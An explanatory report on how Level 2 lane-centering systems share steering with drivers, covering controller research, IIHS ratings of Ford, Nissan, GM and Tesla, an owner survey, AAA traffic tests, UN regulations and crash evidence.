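Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, describe how most of these systems work. The controller treats the driver's torque as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. A controller strong enough to follow the lane precisely would also be hard for the driver to overcome, so carmakers keep it weak. While the driver is steering, the system also switches off the part of the controller that pushes harder the longer an error lasts. As a result, most of these cars follow bends poorly.

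There is also a limit on the driver's torque, above which the motor cuts out until the torque falls. The car therefore shares control during small corrections and trades it during large ones, so a driver who steers hard around a parked van could lose the motor's resistance partway through the swerve. Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), in *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, point out that carmakers set the limit low, which leaves little resistance to lose. The problem gets worse with stronger controllers that keep to the lane more accurately.

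The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared four makes in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). The table shows the reported results.

| System | While the driver steers within the lane | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Keeps steering |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | Keeps steering |
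| GM Super Cruise | Stops steering | Resumes once the driver has re-centred the car and stopped steering, sometimes after a lag |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops steering | Stays off until the driver reactivates it |

In the tests behind IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), most of the 14 systems kept lane centering on when the driver steered. Only Super Cruise and two Tesla systems switched it off.

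### Changes since 2024

GM's design has changed little, although GM describes it differently from IIHS. GM's *Super Cruise 101* (2025) calls it "a collaborative experience". When a driver steers to one side to avoid a pothole, a light on the wheel flashes blue to show that the driver is steering. Once the car is back in the middle of the lane and the wheel is steady, the light turns green and Super Cruise steers again. In 2026, Buick, a GM brand, still described Super Cruise as "active" while the blue light was on. An owner could reasonably take that to mean the system was still helping to steer.

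GM has also added Hands-On Steering Assist to some 2026 and 2027 models. It centres the car on most roads with visible lane markings, including roads where hands-free driving is unavailable. Chevrolet's *How to use Super Cruise* tells drivers to steer manually when necessary, but does not specify whether the assistance stays on when they do. If the car fails to register that they have taken over, it advises them to grip the front and back of the wheel in two places and turn it slightly.

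In August 2026, Tesla's Model Y manual still described using the steering wheel to disengage Autosteer, the lane-centering part of Autopilot. But InsideEVs reports that new Model 3 and Model Y cars no longer come with Autosteer. Buyers get cruise control and a 30-day trial of Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that the driver must still supervise.

Even an experienced owner can be surprised when overriding the automatic steering switches off different features in a new car. In a complaint to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), someone who had driven a 2021 Model Y for four years described a new 2026 one. Overriding the automatic steering had left cruise control running in the old car, but in the new one it switched off both, which the owner discovered in heavy motorway traffic. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but it is a clear example of how a habit learned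 in one car can cause a mode error in the next.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving can also switch itself on. According to Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026), it can do so when a collision is imminent, when the driver seems heavily distracted, or when the driver seems to have switched it off by accident. The last case could cause an authority conflict if the driver had switched it off on purpose.

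The classification of the Ford and Nissan systems dates from IIHS's 2024 tests, and a software update could change how either one responds to the driver.

### What owners believe about their cars

Mueller and colleagues conducted an online survey from August 2023 to March 2024 of 1,260 people who regularly used one of these systems: 316 Tesla owners, 316 GM owners, 314 Ford owners and 314 Nissan or Infiniti owners. To screen out people unfamiliar with the system, the researchers showed respondents a picture of the car's display and asked where to find, for example, whether the steering assistance was on.

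Owners then watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, and said how their own system would respond. Most people in every group believed it would stay on. This is true of the Ford and Nissan systems but not of the Tesla and GM ones. A Tesla owner with this belief might move over for a lorry and then let go of the wheel, not realising that the car had stopped steering.

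The survey suggests that switching off completely often fails to prevent this kind of mode confusion, although it is meant to do so by ensuring that the driver and the automation never steer at the same time. Mueller and colleagues conclude that cooperative steering is the more intuitive design because it matches what most people expect. That is plausible, but the similar answers in all four groups also suggest that many owners were guessing. Some Ford and Nissan owners may have been right only because their cars matched the most common guess.

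Owners were also confused about when they could let go of the wheel. Tesla and Nissan required hands on the wheel, yet 45 per cent of Tesla owners and 38 per cent of Nissan owners thought their system allowed at least 30 seconds of hands-free driving. GM and Ford allowed hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59 per cent of GM owners and 46 per cent of Ford owners thought their systems were not designed for long periods of hands-free driving.

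Only 13 to 18 per cent of the owners in each group preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66 to 76 per cent preferred to let the system handle it. Owners who thought they drove better than the system were more likely to want to be involved.

### What owners say they would do

Mueller and colleagues also showed each owner three videos, filmed from a car of the same make with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line beside it. In the third, the pickup first weaved in and out of its lane. Owners chose whether they would have zero, one or two hands on the wheel.

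| Scene | No hands: Tesla, GM | No hands: Ford, Nissan | Ford and Nissan owners compared with the others, after adjustment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 7%, 9% | 11%, 4% | 3% less likely | 34% less to 41% more likely |
| Pickup on the line | 8%, 10% | 7%, 4% | 40% less likely | 61% to 9% less likely |
| Pickup weaving | 9%, 11% | 7%, 3% | 48% less likely | 67% to 22% less likely |

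The adjustment accounts for how often people said they generally drove hands-free. The confidence interval is the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.

Few people in any group chose "no hands", so the reductions of 40 and 48 per cent are small in absolute terms. In the second scene, an average of about 9 per cent chose it for the two makes without the cooperative design, compared with 5.5 per cent for the two makes with it. In the third scene, the averages were 10 and 5 per cent. The cooperative design might therefore account for four or five more people in every hundred keeping a hand on the wheel.

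There was no detectable difference on the clear road, but the interval is wide enough to include a reduction of a third. The survey therefore doesn't show that cooperative steering matters only when the road looks dangerous.

The result holds for both kinds of system, which is one reason to take it seriously. Among the makes that allowed hands-free driving, fewer Ford owners than GM owners chose "no hands" in the two riskier scenes. Among those that required hands on the wheel, fewer Nissan owners than Tesla owners did.

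Owners of cooperative systems were also 36 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane on the clear road (confidence interval 3 to 77 per cent), 26 per cent more likely beside the pickup on the line (8 to 45 per cent) and 29 per cent more likely beside the weaving pickup (12 to 46 per cent). IIHS's explanation is that people become less willing to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time.

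However, these answers describe intentions, and they fit poorly with what the same people reported about their habits. In every group, 30 to 33 per cent said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time, but only 4 to 11 per cent chose "no hands" on the clear road, where letting go would be most tempting. People may be more cautious when answering questions about a video than they are on a long drive. If this is more true of one make's owners than another's, the survey could show a difference between them that doesn't exist on the road.

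The owners had also chosen their own cars, and the groups differed in ways that the lane centering could not directly explain. When asked what they would do on the clear road without automation, 27 per cent of Ford owners and 29 per cent of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side, compared with 16 per cent of Tesla owners and 19 per cent of GM owners. Mueller and colleagues adjusted the steering results for this answer but could not adjust for every difference between Tesla buyers and Nissan buyers. A stronger test would assign the two designs at random and record where drivers put their hands.

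### A controller that does not cut out

Nakade and colleagues, from the Swiss university EPFL and the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT, designed a controller to avoid the compromise between following the lane and yielding to the driver. It measures the driver's torque and calculates how far that torque would turn an imaginary steering system with a soft spring. It then adds this angle to the automation's own. When the wheel is still, the result is roughly:

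wheel angle = automation's angle + driver's torque / stiffness of the imaginary spring

If the automation is steering at +5° and the imaginary spring has a stiffness of 0.1 Nm per degree, a driver who pushes with 0.5 Nm moves the wheel to +10°. The motor then holds that angle firmly against bumps and the tyres' self-centering, although the driver feels only the soft spring. This is still haptic shared control, because the wheel really moves.

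The controller has two further functions, arbitration and "inclusion". For arbitration, it estimates how stiff the driver's arms are. As the driver stiffens, the motor yields more in the "collaboration" setting, resists more in "competition", and keeps the same stiffness in "co-activity". Inclusion moves the automation's planned path when the driver steers far enough away from it for long enough. It serves the same purpose as Nishimura and colleagues' rule that moves the target to the next lane.

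Five experienced drivers, aged 29 to 44, tried the controller in a real car. They changed lanes and then moved back at 60 km/h, twice with each of the controller's four versions.

| Version | Arbitration | Does the planned path move? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant stiffness | No |
| 2 | Yields as the driver stiffens | No |
| 3 | Constant stiffness | Yes |
| 4 | Yields as the driver stiffens | Yes |

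Effort fell from each version to the next (p < 0.001), with by far the largest drop when the path could move. Steering was smoothest with the fourth version, and significantly smoother than with the first or third.

The comparison almost guaranteed a drop in effort, because in the first two versions the motor kept pulling towards the old lane and the driver had to resist it until returning there. The improvement in smoothness is more informative, but it comes from five people on a planned course, in a car that located itself by precise satellite positioning. Nobody compared the controller with manual steering or with a production system that cuts out, and the automation never failed.

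The arbitration also depends on uncertain estimates. In bench tests, the controller overestimated the driver's stiffness when conditions were steady, and Nakade and colleagues could not confirm that its estimates matched what human drivers were doing. They also left the choice between collaboration and competition to another controller, which they had not designed. That choice is critical because, with a strong competition setting, a driver in the test car could not leave the planned path without reaching the limit of the steering system. This might stop a driver from drifting into a lorry, but it would be dangerous if the planned path led to a collision.

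In an earlier version of the work, Shoji and colleagues recorded a driver steering round roadworks on a winding road. The automation stayed on throughout, and the driver felt a small torque towards the automation's path. Afterwards, the car followed that path again. This shows that the basic method works in a car, but the recording covers only one manoeuvre and has no comparison.

Shoji and colleagues also suggest using shared control for takeover requests. The driver could start steering as soon as the request came, but the automation would stay on until the driver deliberately switched it off, instead of releasing the wheel on a timer as a fixed ramp does. If the driver did nothing, the car could start an emergency manoeuvre.

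Nakade and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of keeping the automation available at all times. The controller smoothly takes back the steering when drivers let go, which could encourage them to let go more often. This would be a problem at Level 2, where drivers have to stay engaged.

### Steering that fights the driver

A system that stays on while the driver steers can still be unpleasant to use. Mueller and colleagues report that some production systems resist so strongly that drivers complain of the car "fighting" them. They cite earlier IIHS research in which drivers more readily accepted automation that made smooth, gentle corrections. Some carmakers now start with strong resistance and reduce it quickly as the driver keeps turning, which is a very short version of the ramps used in handover experiments.

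De Winter predicted that such conflicts would lead drivers to switch the system off. Nakade and colleagues likewise attribute low acceptance of driver assistance to uncomfortable interruptions, but they cite other research for this and did not measure it themselves. The owner survey can't test the prediction because Mueller and colleagues excluded people who rarely or never used their system, including anyone who had stopped using it because of such conflicts.

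Observations of parked cars give a more direct measure. In 2016, IIHS researchers checked cars brought in for servicing and found lane-departure warning or prevention switched on in only about half of the cars that had it. In a more recent check, it was on in nearly nine in ten. These systems usually act only near the edge of the lane, so the figures may not apply to lane centering, which pushes on the wheel continuously.

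### Alerts that drivers miss

The American Automobile Association tested five cars in heavy traffic around Los Angeles in October 2024. Its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) reports 151 cases of poor lane centring over 1,708 miles (2,749 km) and 81 hours of driving, about one every 32 minutes. Testers had to intervene in 73 per cent of these cases. Some cars only drove off-centre, while others steered out of the lane towards another vehicle.

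Lane centering, cruise control or both also switched off 57 times, about once every 85 minutes. AAA found that drivers could miss the icons and sounds that announced this, especially when they were looking at the road, as the manual instructs. They could therefore believe that the car was still steering. AAA did not count how often drivers made this mistake.

In its 2024 ratings, IIHS found that some systems switched off without alerting the driver. Volvo's did so when the driver unfastened the seat belt, and systems from Nissan and BMW did so when the driver disabled certain safety features.

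The two hands-free cars in AAA's test had poor lane centering about once every 64 minutes, compared with once every 24 minutes for the three that required hands on the wheel. This doesn't show that holding the wheel makes the steering worse, because the test compared only five models and the hands-free systems work only on roads that the carmaker has mapped. The hands-free systems also prompted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel every 15 minutes on average, so even these cars produce frequent small handovers.

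### How ratings and rules treat sharing

IIHS tests cooperative steering directly. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The car drives along a straight road at the speed limit, or at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a test track, with lane centering on for at least five seconds.
2. The driver gently steers to one side until the wheels are no more than 30 cm from the lane line, without touching it, and stays there for at least five seconds.
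3. The driver lets go, and the car either holds that position or returns to the centre.

The system earns a good rating if lane centering stays on throughout. If it pauses and resumes within three seconds, the rating is acceptable when the car clearly communicates the change and marginal when it doesn't. The rating is poor if the driver has to reactivate the system. The test driver repeats the manoeuvre three times, and the worst result counts.

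The sideways acceleration in the test must stay below 0.75 metres per second squared. At that limit, moving 75 cm across the lane takes about two seconds, so the test resembles steering around a pothole without hurry and reveals little about an emergency. It also doesn't measure how hard the driver has to push, so a system that resists the driver's steering can still earn a good rating as long as it stays on.

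Cooperative steering counts for little in the overall score. A poor rating for it adds 10 demerits, compared with 30 for poor driver monitoring and 50 for poor safety features. A good overall rating allows at most nine demerits, so a system rated poor for switching off can't be good overall, but it can still be acceptable. In the first ratings, the GMC Sierra with Super Cruise was marginal overall, while the Ford Mustang Mach-E, which had cooperative steering, was poor.

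Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has graded assisted driving since 2020. It gives credit to systems that let the driver steer, for instance round a pothole, without resisting or switching off. Its grading balances how much the car assists against how well it keeps the driver engaged, so strong steering assistance can't fully make up for poor engagement. Like the IIHS ratings, its grades influence buyers and carmakers but don't determine which cars may be sold.

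Approval rules do decide that in Europe and many other places. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, allows lane centering only if the driver can override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons at the rim. On a 38 cm wheel, that is:

50 newtons × 0.19 metres = 9.5 Nm

This limit is high, at more than 11 times the maximum torque of Griffiths and Gillespie's motor. It is about as much as drivers needed against the strong motor in the emergency experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, where most failed to stop a false swerve in time. Production lane centering usually gives way at much lower forces, but the regulation does not require this.

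Regulation 79 also lets carmakers decide whether lane centering stays on, pauses or switches off after the driver overrides it. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers newer systems that assist with both steering and speed. It still holds the driver responsible and requires that the driver can override the system at any time. In the United States, carmakers need no government approval before selling lane centering, so ratings are the main outside pressure on its design.

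### What crash data show

There is little evidence that lane centering prevents crashes, as IIHS concluded in 2024. Jessica Jermakian, its senior vice president of vehicle research, told Motor1 in *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering, and that drivers are more likely to be distracted when using them. By contrast, automatic braking and collision warnings cut front-to-rear crashes by about half.

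IIHS's crash research has included Nissans with ProPILOT Assist, a cooperative system, and found no convincing evidence that the automation itself prevented crashes. Cooperative steering therefore doesn't guarantee a measurable safety benefit. But the research compared cars with and without the automation, not cooperative systems with ones that switch off, so it can't show whether Nissan's design is safer than Tesla's.

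Comparing the two makes' crash rates would not answer that question either, because their cars differ in speed, price, driver monitoring and where people use the automation. A carmaker could provide much better evidence by releasing a software update that changes only the response to steering, giving it to a random half of its cars first, and comparing the two groups' crashes per mile driven with lane centering on.
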